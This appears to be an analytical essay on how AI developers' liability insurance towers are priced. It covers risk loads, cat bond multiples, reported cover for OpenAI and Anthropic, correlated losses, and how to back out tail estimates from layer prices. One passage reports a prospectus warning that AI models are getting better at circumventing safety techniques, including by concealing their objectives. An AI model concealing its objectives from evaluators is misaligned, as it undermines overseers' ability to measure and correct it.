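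The pattern still holds in 2026, although the multiples are generally lower. Buttonwood's multiple rises from 3.1 to 4.5 across the three tranches that cover single storms. Class D has by far the highest multiple, but it isn't strictly comparable because it covers Mangrove's total storm losses for the year. Artemis reports that Class D pays for losses between $48m and $96m and has a 0.42% chance of paying anything. Investors may have doubted that a model could estimate such a small chance accurately, or they may have refused to tie up their money for much less than 6%.

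Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) found the same pattern across the market. Some tranches with low expected losses had multiples above 10, while the riskiest tranche of the quarter paid a 26% spread on an expected loss of 13.09%, a multiple of about 2. Loads also move with the supply of capital. The average second-quarter multiple fell from 4.82 in 2023 to 3.14 in 2025 and 2.29 in 2026. Evans (2026) reports in *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* that spreads had reached that level by October.

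Few prices exist for risks as remote as the example's top layer, which has an expected loss of 0.26%. Only 6% of the money raised in the second quarter of 2026 went into tranches with an expected loss below 1%. *Cat bond market breadth expands* (Evans, 2026) describes new bonds as concentrated between 1% and 3%.

### Layer prices that add up

A broker can divide the same $500m of cover into layers in many ways. Venter (1991), in *Premium Calculation Implications of Reinsurance Without Arbitrage*, argues that in a competitive market the total premium should not depend on how the risks are divided or combined, because otherwise someone could make a riskless profit by repackaging them.

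Venter gives the example of 100 truck drivers who can buy insurance separately or as a group. If their accidents are independent, the standard deviation of the group's losses is only ten times that of one driver. An insurer whose risk load was proportional to the standard deviation would therefore charge the group ten times one driver's load, not 100 times. A reinsurer could then take on the drivers one by one, pass them on as a group and keep up to 90% of the load without bearing any risk. Charging more for risks insured together than separately also fails. If an insurer charges a couple extra because they own two mobile homes in the same windy trailer park, they can avoid the surcharge by buying two policies.

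Venter concludes that prices add up only if they are expected losses under an adjusted loss curve. If we again cut a layer into thin slices, the price of each slice per dollar of cover can serve as the adjusted probability that a loss reaches it. If prices add up, the layer's price is the area under the curve of these adjusted probabilities. An actuary can therefore price a layer by calculating its expected loss with a higher exceedance curve that already includes the risk load.

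The actuary Shaun Wang developed a widely used version of this method in the 1990s. Wang applies a fixed function g to the exceedance curve, which raises small probabilities proportionally more than large ones:

premium for the layer from a to b = ∫ₐᵇ g(S(x)) dx.

A simple choice is g(S) = S^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.8, the insurer prices a one-in-a-hundred chance as if it were 2.5 in a hundred, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance as if it were 6.3 in ten thousand. In the example tower, the layer of $40m excess of $10m would then cost 7.5% on line, a little under twice its loss on line. The top layer would cost 0.84%, more than three times its loss on line.

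Applying this function to a Pareto tail multiplies the tail exponent by ρ. The developer's losses have an exponent of 1, but the layer prices follow a curve with an exponent of 0.8. An outsider who mistook the prices for expected losses would think the tail was heavier than the insurers believe it is.

An adjusted curve can also produce prices that barely fall from one layer to the next. Venter shows this with losses that have a tail exponent of 2 and a pricing curve with an exponent of only 0.1. A layer of $1m excess of $51m has about 1/1,300 of the expected loss of a layer of $1m excess of $1m, but its price is only 30% lower. Anyone comparing these prices could easily conclude that the insurer had a minimum rate on line.

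A minimum price for every contract would violate Venter's rule, because a reinsurer could collect the minimum on each of two remote risks, then pass them on together and pay it only once. Venter assumes that such trades cost little and that someone is always willing to take the other side. A minimum could last longer in a market where each insurer will take only a small share of a risk.

The table below shows the price of the example tower's top layer under each of these pricing methods, excluding expenses. The last column is the price under the heavier tail divided by the price under the lighter one.

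| How the insurer sets the price | Rate on line, exponent 1 | Rate on line, exponent 1.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss only | 0.26% | 0.041% | 6.2 |
| Adjusted curve with ρ = 0.8 | 0.84% | 0.19% | 4.3 |
| Expected loss plus the load fitted to the 16 tranches | 3.07% | 1.17% | 2.6 |
| Full limit held for this layer alone | 7.10% | 6.90% | 1.03 |

All four prices depend on the tail exponent, but less so as more of the premium pays for capital. In the last row, the two prices are so close that a small difference in expenses would hide the tail's effect.

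### How underwriters price high layers in practice

Many liability underwriters use a cruder method. Economidis (2021) explains in *Does anyone really know what time it is* that underwriters of excess professional liability, which covers mistakes in professional work, usually price a layer as a percentage of the premium for the layer below. The standard benchmark for layers of equal size is 60%. Economidis, an underwriter, thinks these habits show that the profession has only a vague idea of the odds.

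Economidis compares two ways of building a $20m tower for the same company. In both, the first $10m of cover costs $100,000 and each policy costs 60% as much as the one below it. If the tower has two $10m policies, the upper one costs $60,000. If it has four $5m policies, they cost $62,500, $37,500, $22,500 and $13,500, so the second $10m of cover costs $36,000, which is 40% less for the same risk. The total premium falls from $160,000 to $136,000. Venter's argument rules out this kind of inconsistency, but at least one broker told Economidis that they sometimes arrange a tower to take advantage of it.

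The gap between the two approaches is much larger for taller towers. If every new layer is $10m and costs 60% of the one below, an $80m tower costs about $246,000, and a tower of any height costs less than $250,000. Economidis suggests basing the price of new cover on the total premium underneath instead. If an underwriter doubled the tower three times from $10m, each time charging 60% of that total for the new cover, the $80m tower would cost about $410,000. The same 60% can therefore imply a thin tail or a very heavy one, depending on the size of the layers.

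Pricing each layer at a fixed percentage of the one below also removes the clearest evidence about the tail, which is how quickly prices fall from layer to layer. Suppose the AI developer's cover from $100m to $500m were split into four $100m layers. With a tail exponent of 1, their expected losses would be $693,000, $405,000, $288,000 and $223,000, so before any load the second, third and fourth layers would cost 58%, 71% and 78% of the layer below. With an exponent of 1.5, the percentages would be 44%, 60% and 68%. An underwriter who charged 60% at every step would produce the same pattern of prices with either exponent.

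When underwriters price each layer as a percentage of the one below, the top layer's price can also reflect information that is irrelevant to it. In Insurance Insider US's *Excess casualty*, an underwriter explains that umbrella insurers are hurt by frequent settlements of $1m to $5m, rather than by the occasional $25m loss. If these settlements push up the umbrella's price by 10% and every underwriter above keeps the usual percentage, the price of a layer attaching at $300m also rises by 10%, even though a $5m settlement is very weak evidence about $300m losses.

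Economidis says that the benchmark varies between parts of the market and that underwriters adjust it for particular customers. In The Insurer's *Nuanced umbrella/excess casualty market emerges as rate increases begin to ease* (2021), a broker at Aon describes towers for hazardous businesses in which the umbrella's price had leveled off but the prices of the layers above could still rise by 40% or 50%. The underwriters of those layers must have changed the percentage. They may have become more worried about very large losses or known that the buyer had few other insurers to choose from.

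Many insurers also set a minimum price per million, and so a minimum rate on line. Suppose the example's insurers use the adjusted curve with ρ = 0.8 but never charge less than 1% on line. The top layer would cost 1% with either tail exponent, so its price would show only that the insurers' calculated price was no higher than 1%. The lower layers' prices would still distinguish the two exponents, because only the top layer would be at the minimum with an exponent of 1, while every layer attaching at $100m or higher would be with an exponent of 1.5. The height at which prices stop falling can therefore be more informative than the price at the top.

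The minimum that liability insurers charge is probably much lower than Kreps's stand-alone figure of 6.9%. In a four-policy tower that Economidis presents as perfectly normal for the market, the highest layer has a rate on line of 0.27%. That layer starts at only $15m, where losses should be far more common than at $300m. Insurers who sell at such rates must be relying heavily on pooling, or charging too little.

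Insurers can also respond to a risk by selling less cover for it. *The Insurer* reported in 2021 that the standard share of an umbrella program had fallen from $25m to $15m, and that some insurers wanted to reduce it to $10m. Insurers higher in the tower typically offered no more than the umbrella insurer did. An underwriter at Sompo in Bermuda said that cutting the size of each share was the only way to make results less volatile. Reinsurers also set limits. Hamilton's *Umbrella & Excess Casualty* page gives $5m as the normal maximum for any one insurer that Hamilton covers.

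When insurers respond to a risk by cutting their shares, the price reflects less of their opinion about it. An underwriter who becomes worried about AI could reduce a $25m share to $10m and leave the rate on line unchanged. If all eight insurers on the top layer did this, the layer would need twenty insurers, but someone who saw only the premium would not notice. If the broker had trouble finding the last few insurers, the price might have to rise to attract them, and it would then reflect the views of the most reluctant participants more than the average view.

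Small shares also give each insurer less reason to investigate. At 1% on line, $10m of cover brings in $100,000 a year, which has to pay for claims, expenses and capital. That wouldn't fund much original research into how an AI system might cause a $300m loss. Most of the twenty insurers would probably rely on the same broker's presentation and look at what insurers on the layers below had charged, so the price they agreed on would reflect fewer than twenty independent estimates.

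## How much AI liability cover has been sold, and why does it stop where it does?

Very few of the figures in the example tower are publicly known for any real AI developer. Companies rarely disclose their liability cover, so most of what outsiders know comes from newspaper reports citing unnamed sources and from one share prospectus. The reports and prospectus give a few limits and losses, but no layer prices.

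### What OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. According to Carrier Management (2025), one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was significantly lower, but all agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI would need against a series of multibillion-dollar claims. The layers, premiums and policy wording behind the $300m do not appear to be public.

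OpenAI was also considering paying claims itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* describes a plan for a form of self-insurance drawing on the roughly $60bn OpenAI had raised from investors. The Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* adds that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, but did not have one. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet-era liabilities. A captive's premium would be poor evidence about risk because the buyer owns the seller.

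Anthropic has already had a liability loss three times the size of the whole example tower. It agreed to pay $1.5bn to authors who sued it for using pirated books to train its models. A federal judge approved the settlement in July 2026 (*Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*, Claims Journal, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay the whole settlement. The insurers' share does not appear to be public, and could be $1bn or almost nothing. If Anthropic had owned the example tower and every policy in it had covered the claim, the insurers would have paid $500m, a third of the settlement.

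The settlement also casts doubt on the example's loss curves. With a tail exponent of 1, a developer has a loss above $1.5bn once in 1,500 years, and with an exponent of 1.5, once in about 18,000 years. Anthropic agreed to pay that much less than five years after its founding, so an underwriter who had used either curve for copyright claims would have to discard it. The settlement is much weaker evidence about accidents, because it came from how people at the company acquired training data, not from anything an AI system did.

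Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before its first public sale of shares, contains the most direct statement by a developer about the limits of insurance. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the warning also covers insurers' expertise. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* also quotes Anthropic as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

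I don't think these sentences are much evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so they have reason to include remote ones. Anthropic's warning is about how large the harm from a catastrophe would be, and it would be just as true if the annual chance were one in ten or one in a million.

Sellers also mentions two other insurance matters in the filing, Anthropic's uncapped indemnities and the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance. An uncapped indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses without limit, which can cost more than any policy will pay. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when people sue a company's leaders over how they ran it. It is priced separately, so shareholder lawsuits could raise its price even if nobody had changed their mind about how often AI systems cause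 accidents.

OpenAI may eventually publish something similar. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company submitted draft documents to the US securities regulator in June. The documents are confidential, and OpenAI said it had not decided when to go public.

### Smaller policies and cover nobody counted

Insurers also sell stand-alone AI policies, with limits of about $2m to $50m. Testudo recently launched one for businesses whose generative AI system causes harm. Its chief executive told S&P Global that the market was a "fairly unique niche". Even a complete price list for such policies would mostly be evidence about losses in the bottom two policies of the example tower.

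The total amount of AI cover is larger than these figures suggest, but nobody can say by how much. An ordinary liability policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay when an AI system injures someone. The Testudo executive said that many insurers don't realize they have this exposure, and that traditional underwriters are growing concerned as they pay claims for a risk they didn't mean to cover. Insurers have started to exclude AI from such policies, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of their requests to do so. While the cover remains, its price reflects little or no judgment about AI risk, because the underwriter who set it wasn't thinking about AI.

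The table shows where the public figures fall in the example tower. It includes a 2025 case in which, according to EconoFact, a jury awarded more than $240m against Tesla over a single fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software.

| Public figure | Amount | Where it would fall in the example tower |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of stand-alone AI policies | about $2m to $50m | Between the primary policy and the top of the first excess layer |
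| Tesla verdict | more than $240m | At least $40m into the layer of $100m excess of $200m |
| OpenAI's reported cover | up to $300m (one source says much less) | The attachment point of the top layer |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5bn | $1bn above the top |

No layer price for an AI developer's tower appears to be public, so for now any probability an outsider derives from such prices is hypothetical. The limits are real evidence, though, and the remaining question is why they are hundreds of millions of dollars rather than tens of billions.

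### Insurers have the capital, but not for one company

Insurers have enough money for a bigger tower, so a lack of it can't be why cover stops where it does. US property and casualty insurers together hold more than $1tn of surplus, which is what would be left if they paid everything they expect to owe. Insurers worldwide have paid more than $100bn for natural disasters in each of several recent years. A $5bn AI loss would be about 0.5% of the US surplus, while a $5tn loss would be several times the surplus. Anthropic's warning about the industry as a whole is therefore plainly right for a $5tn loss and wrong for a $5bn one, if insurers could be persuaded to share it.

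Insurers' capital already backs millions of other policies, and each insurer risks only a small share of its capital on any one customer. If each insurer covers $10m, $300m of cover takes 30 insurers, and a $5bn tower would take 500. A broker could therefore run out of insurers while the industry still had plenty of capital.

Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said the insurance sector broadly lacked enough capacity for the companies that provide AI models. The comment appeared in the same Financial Times report that disclosed OpenAI's cover. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) also summarizes that report. Aon arranges this cover, so Kalinich was well placed to know what insurers were offering, but a broker also has an interest in persuading them to offer more.

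Semafor compares the shortage to the early years of cyber insurance. In the 2010s insurers had no record of cyberattacks to price from and took heavy losses. They adapted by raising premiums, narrowing cover and building better models. If AI cover follows the same path, limits could rise for years because underwriters had become more comfortable with the risk, even if the risk stayed the same or got worse.

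### One failure, thousands of claims

In the Financial Times article *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*, Kalinich says that insurers could afford a loss of $400m or $500m at one company whose AI gave wrong prices or diagnoses, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused a thousand or ten thousand losses at once.

Shared failures undo the savings from pooling, and the effect on price can be large. Suppose an insurer sells $10m policies to 1,000 businesses that all use the same AI model. Each business has a 1% chance a year of a total loss, so the insurer expects to pay $100m a year whatever the cause of the losses. How much money it has to keep ready depends on whether the losses come together:

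- If they are independent, the insurer will have about ten in a typical year, and more than 21 in fewer than one year in a thousand. Keeping $210m ready is enough for the one-in-a-thousand standard.
- If they all come from failures of the shared model, the insurer has no losses in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. It has to keep the full $10bn ready.

With the same returns as in the previous section, Kreps's equations give a price of about 1.0% on line for the independent policies and 7.8% for the others.

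The losses don't have to be perfectly correlated for this to happen. Suppose a common failure accounts for only a fifth of each customer's risk, a 0.2% chance per year, and the rest is independent. A failure that hits everyone still happens more often than once in a thousand years, so the insurer needs the full $10bn and the price remains 7.8%. An underwriter who thinks a shared failure is fairly unlikely could therefore price the policies as though every loss would come from one, or decline to sell them.

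Cyber insurers have had near misses of this kind. Failures at "upstream" providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure contributed to recent near misses, according to an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for American liability actuaries. The article suggests that actuaries revisit their frequency assumptions because models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, could make effective attacks easier.

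But Kalinich's fear explains the shortage of cover for AI's users better than it explains the size of a developer's own tower. If a faulty model leads 10,000 customers to sue its developer, an insurer with a $10m share of the developer's tower loses $10m, just as it would if one customer had sued for a huge sum, because its aggregate limit caps the total it pays. If the insurer had instead sold a separate policy to each of the 10,000 customers, it could have to pay up to the limit on every policy.

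The two kinds of cover interact because an insurer that covers both a developer and its customers could lose money on all of them in the same week. So could a reinsurer that covers many insurers. The insurer may cut its share of the developer's tower to make room for policies it has already sold to customers. There are also only a handful of leading developers, so an insurer can't balance one developer's tower against hundreds of similar but unrelated ones. It can still balance a small share against cover for hurricanes, train crashes and defective drugs, so small shares are easier to offer than large ones.

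### Why underwriters dislike unknown odds

An underwriter may find a risk with a known 50% chance of paying out easier to price than one whose chance experts put anywhere between 0.01% and 1%. Economists call the second kind of risk ambiguous. An insurer that cared only about its average result would use its best estimate of the probability and charge the same for an ambiguous risk as for a well-understood one with the same average loss.

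Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers and found that they don't do this (*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, 1993). For the underwriters, they sent questionnaires to randomly chosen insurance companies, and 171 people at 43 companies replied, about a fifth of those asked. Each questionnaire described risks such as an earthquake or a leaking underground storage tank. The probability was well established in some versions and disputed by experts in others, and the size of the loss was either known or uncertain. When both were unclear, the underwriters' average premiums were roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as high as when both were known.

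The design isolates the effect of ambiguity well, because the best estimate of the expected loss stayed the same across the versions. However, the underwriters were not risking money, and those who answer a long questionnaire may differ from those who don't. Earthquakes and leaking tanks were familiar risks with some record of losses, so the survey does not measure how much underwriters would add for a risk with no record.

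A markup of that size would turn the 0.26% loss on line of the example tower's top layer into a price between 0.36% and 0.46%. An outsider who ignored ambiguity would overestimate the underwriter's probability by the same 40% to 80%, a modest error compared with the factor of six between the two tail exponents. If insurers treated AI the way the surveyed underwriters treated earthquakes, ambiguity would make AI cover more expensive but wouldn't stop them from selling it.

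Some of the markup may be sensible. Take the 1,000 policies again, with independent losses, but suppose the insurer thinks the chance of a loss is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. Its best estimate is still 1%, but if the higher figure is right, it is right for all 1,000 policies. The insurer therefore needs to keep more than $300m ready instead of $210m. Under Kreps's equations this raises the price by less than a tenth, well short of the survey's 40% to 80%. The underwriters, though, were pricing policies one at a time rather than as a pool of 1,000.

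Competition gives insurers another reason for caution. If three underwriters estimate the chance of a loss at 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.8%, and the true chance is the average, 0.4%, then the underwriter with the lowest estimate is too low by a factor of four. If each charges according to their own estimate, the buyer will pick that one. An underwriter who understands this will add more to the price when rivals' estimates are likely to vary widely. The effect is weaker near the top of a tower, where the broker also needs some of the underwriters with higher estimates.

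For AI, underwriters also have trouble getting the information that would narrow the range. Pocock, writing for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, asks what it means for reinsurers when a developer deliberately withholds its most capable models from the people reinsurers rely on to evaluate them. Anthropic withheld Mythos because of what the model could do to other people's software. That seems a good reason, but withholding the model leaves outside underwriters with little to examine.

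We would usually expect the seller of a dangerous product to know much more about it than its insurer. That gives an insurer a reason to refuse cover rather than raise the price, because the developers who accept a very high price may be the ones who know they are likely to need it. But developers' knowledge also has limits. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes models getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and warns that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are as a result. Even an underwriter with full access to Anthropic's test results would have to judge how far to believe them.

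### Why buyers stop too

An insurance tower may be short because the company didn't want more cover, even if insurers would have sold it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Such a company can lose only what it has, so it has too little reason to prevent the harm or to buy insurance against it.

Suppose a developer with $1bn of assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $5bn of harm. Full insurance would cost at least $5m a year, the expected harm. Without insurance, the owners' expected loss is only $1m a year, because an accident would cost them their $1bn and leave the victims without the other $4bn. Full insurance would therefore cost the owners at least $4m a year more than it saved them on average, and most of the benefit would go to the victims.

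Buying a smaller policy makes even less sense for this accident. If the developer buys $1bn of cover, the insurer pays $1bn to the victims, but the developer still owes $4bn and goes bankrupt. Its owners have spent at least $1m a year on premiums and saved nothing. The policy is useful to them only against smaller losses, where it could prevent bankruptcy.

Shavell's argument would fit a small AI company well, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic or OpenAI would stop buying cover at a few hundred million dollars, because both could pay for much larger losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic has about $131bn on hand. The $1.5bn settlement is around 1% of this, and a $5bn loss would be under 4%. The company has other uses for the money, including roughly $800bn of commitments to buy computing power, but it could still pay for losses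 far above the top of any tower mentioned so far.

A company this rich has a different reason not to buy more, which is that it can carry the risk itself for less. At the stand-alone price of 7.1% on line from the previous section, the example's $200m top layer would cost $14.2m a year to cover an expected loss of $511,000. A company with $131bn could keep that risk and, on average, save almost all of the premium. Even at 0.84%, the premium would be $1.7m, more than three times the expected loss. Large companies do pay more than the expected loss for cover, because it protects them from sudden bad news and because customers and lenders sometimes insist on it, but there is a limit to what those benefits are worth.

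The buyer's position therefore depends on the size of the loss. For a few hundred million dollars, a rich developer can choose between insurance and its own savings. For several billion, it would mostly have to rely on its own money, even if it preferred insurance. For harms in the trillions, Shavell's argument applies to every developer. A $5tn loss would be 38 times Anthropic's cash and about six times the $852bn at which investors valued OpenAI, according to O'Brien. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they have almost no financial reason to insure against such a loss, even if they think it quite likely.

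Some evidence suggests that insurers, not buyers, set the limit in 2025. EconoFact reported that the largest AI companies were struggling to buy as much insurance as they wanted, and OpenAI's sources agreed that its cover was too small. Neither source gives the price the companies were willing to pay, and a buyer who complains that cover isn't available may mean that it isn't available cheaply. Anthropic's finances have also changed since then. Semafor put the money Anthropic had raised at $32bn when OpenAI's cover became public, about a quarter of what Anthropic now has on hand.

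Developers have little interest in buying insurance against the largest AI harms, where it could do the most to improve safety. A LawAI blog post argues that insurance improves safety most when the insured would otherwise have too little reason to take care. For example, homeowners may neglect fire safety because part of the benefit goes to their neighbors, but an insurer covering most of the street has reason to care about every house. Developers' incentives to prevent the largest AI harms are weakest for the same reason that they have little interest in the cover.

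### How tall are the towers in other industries?

If insurers thought AI was uniquely dangerous, we might expect AI developers to have unusually short towers. OpenAI's reported $300m isn't unusual. It equals the median that Chubb reported for manufacturers. OpenAI is worth vastly more than a typical manufacturer, so it might want a taller tower, but insurers seem to have offered it roughly what they offer other large industrial customers. (If the true figure is significantly lower, as one source said, the comparison is less flattering to AI.)

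Some industries have much more cover. The International Group of P&I Clubs, the main mutual insurers of the world's shipping, share large claims and jointly buy reinsurance for even larger ones, which gives a shipowner around $3bn of cover for most kinds of accident. The biggest airlines carry about $2bn. Both industries have decades of claims history, thousands of ships or aircraft whose accidents rarely share a cause, and rules or contracts that oblige operators to be insured. AI developers have none of these advantages. A shipping tower could therefore be ten times as tall as an AI one even if a billion-dollar accident were equally likely in both industries.

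Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because accidents are rare and the worst are enormous. US law requires the operator of a large reactor to have $500m of private insurance for each site, the same amount as the example tower. That figure reflects how much a pool of private insurers has been willing to provide rather than how bad an accident can get. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than ¥20tn, well over $100bn.

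### What can we learn from a refusal?

An insurer may refuse to sell cover however unlikely it thinks a loss is, so a refusal doesn't put a minimum on its estimate of the probability. Suppose a broker asks an insurer for $10m of the example's top layer and the insurer says no. The insurer might expect a loss above $300m within a decade. It might also think such a loss almost impossible, but have no room left under its reinsurance contract, have sold too many policies to the developer's customers, or lack an underwriter who understands AI. If it requires Kreps's stand-alone minimum of 6.9% on line and the buyer won't pay more than 2%, it will refuse even if it believes the chance of a loss is zero.

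When nearly every insurer refuses to sell a layer, we often learn more about how likely insurers think a large loss is from one sale than from another refusal. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that an insurer expects a loss above $300m once in 100 years or once in 1,000 years. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that insurers of the first kind refuse to sell the layer 90% of the time and those of the second kind 80% of the time, because most of their reasons for refusing have nothing to do with the odds. A refusal then raises the chance that the insurer is the more pessimistic kind from 50% to only 53%, while a sale lowers it to 33%.

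An insurer's refusal is more informative when we can compare it with cover the same insurer offered. An insurer that puts $10m into a railway's tower but nothing into an AI developer's at the same height and price has capital to spare. It must think AI is riskier, more correlated with its other business or harder to understand, though we can't tell which. Comparing two layers of the same tower is more informative. An insurer that offers $10m excess of $300m but refuses to put $10m just above a $10m primary policy would risk the same sum on the same company and technology in either layer. Unless the low layer's price was unusually poor, the insurer probably expects losses of $10m to $20m to be much more common than the broker's price allows for.

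## How can a tail estimate be worked back from a tower's prices?

No AI developer's layer prices are public. If one published them, an outsider could reverse the underwriter's calculation by subtracting expenses and the risk load from each premium and treating the remainder as the layer's expected loss. The tail exponent could then be estimated from the expected losses of two or more layers.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used a similar method to estimate how much US nuclear reactor operators gained from a law that caps their liability. They combined the premiums operators paid for their first $160m of liability cover with an official estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, and used these to fit a curve covering accidents of every size. Economists later found several problems with the result, most of which would also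 arise with AI.

### From premium to exceedance curve

The outsider first needs each layer's premium, limit and terms. An insurer usually covers only a share of a layer, so the outsider has to scale its premium up to the whole layer before dividing by the layer's limit. In an example from Robbin (2009), *Monitoring Renewal Rate Change on Cat-Exposed Excess Property Business*, a widget manufacturer pays an insurer $50,000 for $5m of a $25m layer. The insurer has a fifth of the layer, so the whole layer costs $250,000, a rate on line of 1%.

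Misreading a policy's terms can badly distort the estimate. Nuclear insurers paid the first $160m of any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell thought they covered only accidents that cost less than $160m in total. If a premium covers only smaller accidents, those accidents must be more likely to justify the same price, so the mistake raised the estimated probability of accidents of every size. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that it made the estimated subsidy four to ten times too high.

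The next step is to subtract expenses from the premium. In one of Clark's worked reinsurance examples, commission, brokerage and overheads take 37% of the premium. For the example tower, suppose the developer pays $3.14m for the top layer and 20% of that goes on expenses. That leaves $2.51m, or 1.26% of the $200m limit, for losses and the risk load.

The outsider can't work out the load from prices alone and has to assume one. Walhin (2018), in *Pricing Catastrophe Excess of Loss Reinsurance Using Power Curves and the Generalized Logarithmic Mean*, does this for an example program of property reinsurance. Walhin assumes that reinsurers add 5% of the standard deviation of the layer's losses to the expected loss, then divide by 0.9 to cover other costs. (Walhin also adjusts for a contract term that refills the limit after a loss in return for more premium.) A rate on line of 1.20% then corresponds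 to a loss on line of 0.68%. Walhin describes these conditions as very soft, meaning that reinsurers are charging little for risk. If they added 10% of the standard deviation instead, the same price would correspond to a loss on line of 0.43%.

Clark's "pricing paradox" suggests that this uncertainty will persist. If a reinsurer can price a contract precisely, the losses are probably stable enough for the customer to bear without reinsurance. Companies therefore tend to buy the layers whose expected losses are hardest to separate from the load.

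Once the load is gone, the remainder is the loss on line, the curve's average height across the layer. Exactly where in the layer the curve reaches that height depends on the tail exponent. For an exponent of 1, Walhin shows that the right point is the logarithmic midpoint:

x = (b − a) / ln(b/a)

For the layer of $100m excess of $100m, this is 100 / ln 2, or $144m. For $100m excess of $200m, it is 100 / ln 1.5, or $247m. Their losses on line of 0.693% and 0.405% therefore become two points on the curve, and the exponent is the slope between them on a logarithmic scale:

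α = ln(0.693 / 0.405) / ln(247 / 144) ≈ 1.

If the estimated exponent isn't close to 1, the outsider can use it to recalculate the midpoints and then estimate again. In Walhin's example the exponent settles after a few rounds. With more than two layers, the outsider can estimate the exponent by fitting a regression line through all the points.

Actuaries have standard software for this step. R Project's *Pareto Alpha Between Two Layers* describes a function that finds the Pareto exponent from the limits, attachment points and expected losses of two layers.

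With only one layer, the outsider has to get the slope elsewhere. In *Capping Environmental Liability*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes studied a Canadian reactor whose operator paid C$125,000 a year for C$75m of cover. They subtracted 30% for overheads and the insurer's return, leaving C$87,500. They then fitted the rest of the curve using experts' estimates of the worst possible accident. With a one-in-a-million annual chance of a C$1bn accident, the expected damage from accidents of all sizes was C$0.56m a year. With a one-in-100,000 chance of a C$100bn accident, it was C$146m, about 260 times as much, even though both curves fit the same premium.

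### What a 1% load does to the answer

Suppose the example tower's insurers add a risk load of 1% of the limit to every layer's price. The table leaves out expenses and shows what happens if an outsider mistakes the remaining price for the loss on line.

| Layer | True loss on line | Price with 1% load | Price divided by true loss on line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40m excess of $10m | 4.02% | 5.02% | 1.2 |
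| $50m excess of $50m | 1.39% | 2.39% | 1.7 |
| $100m excess of $100m | 0.69% | 1.69% | 2.4 |
| $100m excess of $200m | 0.41% | 1.41% | 3.5 |
| $200m excess of $300m | 0.26% | 1.26% | 4.9 |

At the bottom, the outsider overestimates the expected loss by a quarter. At the top, the estimate is about five times too high.

The exponent is also wrong. The two $100m layers are priced at 1.69% and 1.41%, which implies an exponent of about 0.35 rather than 1. (Using the geometric midpoint instead of the logarithmic one gives 0.34.) With an exponent of 0.35, doubling the size of a loss cuts its chance by only about a fifth instead of a half, so very large losses look far more likely than the insurers think they are.

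The same thing happens in Walhin's example. A line fitted to the raw rates on line gives an exponent of about 1.2, but one fitted to Walhin's own losses on line gives about 1.4. The effect is smaller here because the program's rates start at 12% and end at 1.20%, so the load is a smaller share of most of them.

The outsider might be able to detect the load from the prices themselves. Going up the tower, neighboring layers give exponents of about 0.7, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.24. If the true tail has a single exponent, these should all be equal, so the outsider could try removing different loads until they are. Removing a load of 1% makes every exponent 1. Removing 1.1% makes them rise from about 1.05 at the bottom of the tower to about 1.5 at the top.

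This works in an invented tower because we know that its tail has one exponent, but the exponent of a real tail may vary. An example program in Morel (2013) has rates on line that fall from 20.70% to 3.75%, and its exponents run from roughly 0.4 in the lower layers to 1.0 at the top. According to the documentation for the R Project software, actuaries sometimes use different exponents for different loss sizes, which lets them match the expected losses of every layer in a tower. A curve that flexible could also match the loaded prices exactly, even if we assumed that they contained no load.

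A more serious problem for estimating catastrophic losses is that prices alone cannot distinguish a flat charge for capital from a belief that a disaster is possible. Suppose the insurers charge no load but believe that, on top of the losses in the curve, there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster that exhausts the whole tower. That belief adds 1% of each layer's limit to its price, exactly as the flat load does, so the two towers have identical prices.

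### Removing the wrong load

An outsider who knows about the load can still get its size wrong. Suppose the true load is 1.2% and the outsider subtracts only 1%. With a tail exponent of 1, the top layer costs 1.46%, so 0.46% remains, made up of 0.26 percentage points of expected losses and 0.2 of leftover load. With an exponent of 1.5, 0.24% remains, and five-sixths of it is leftover load.

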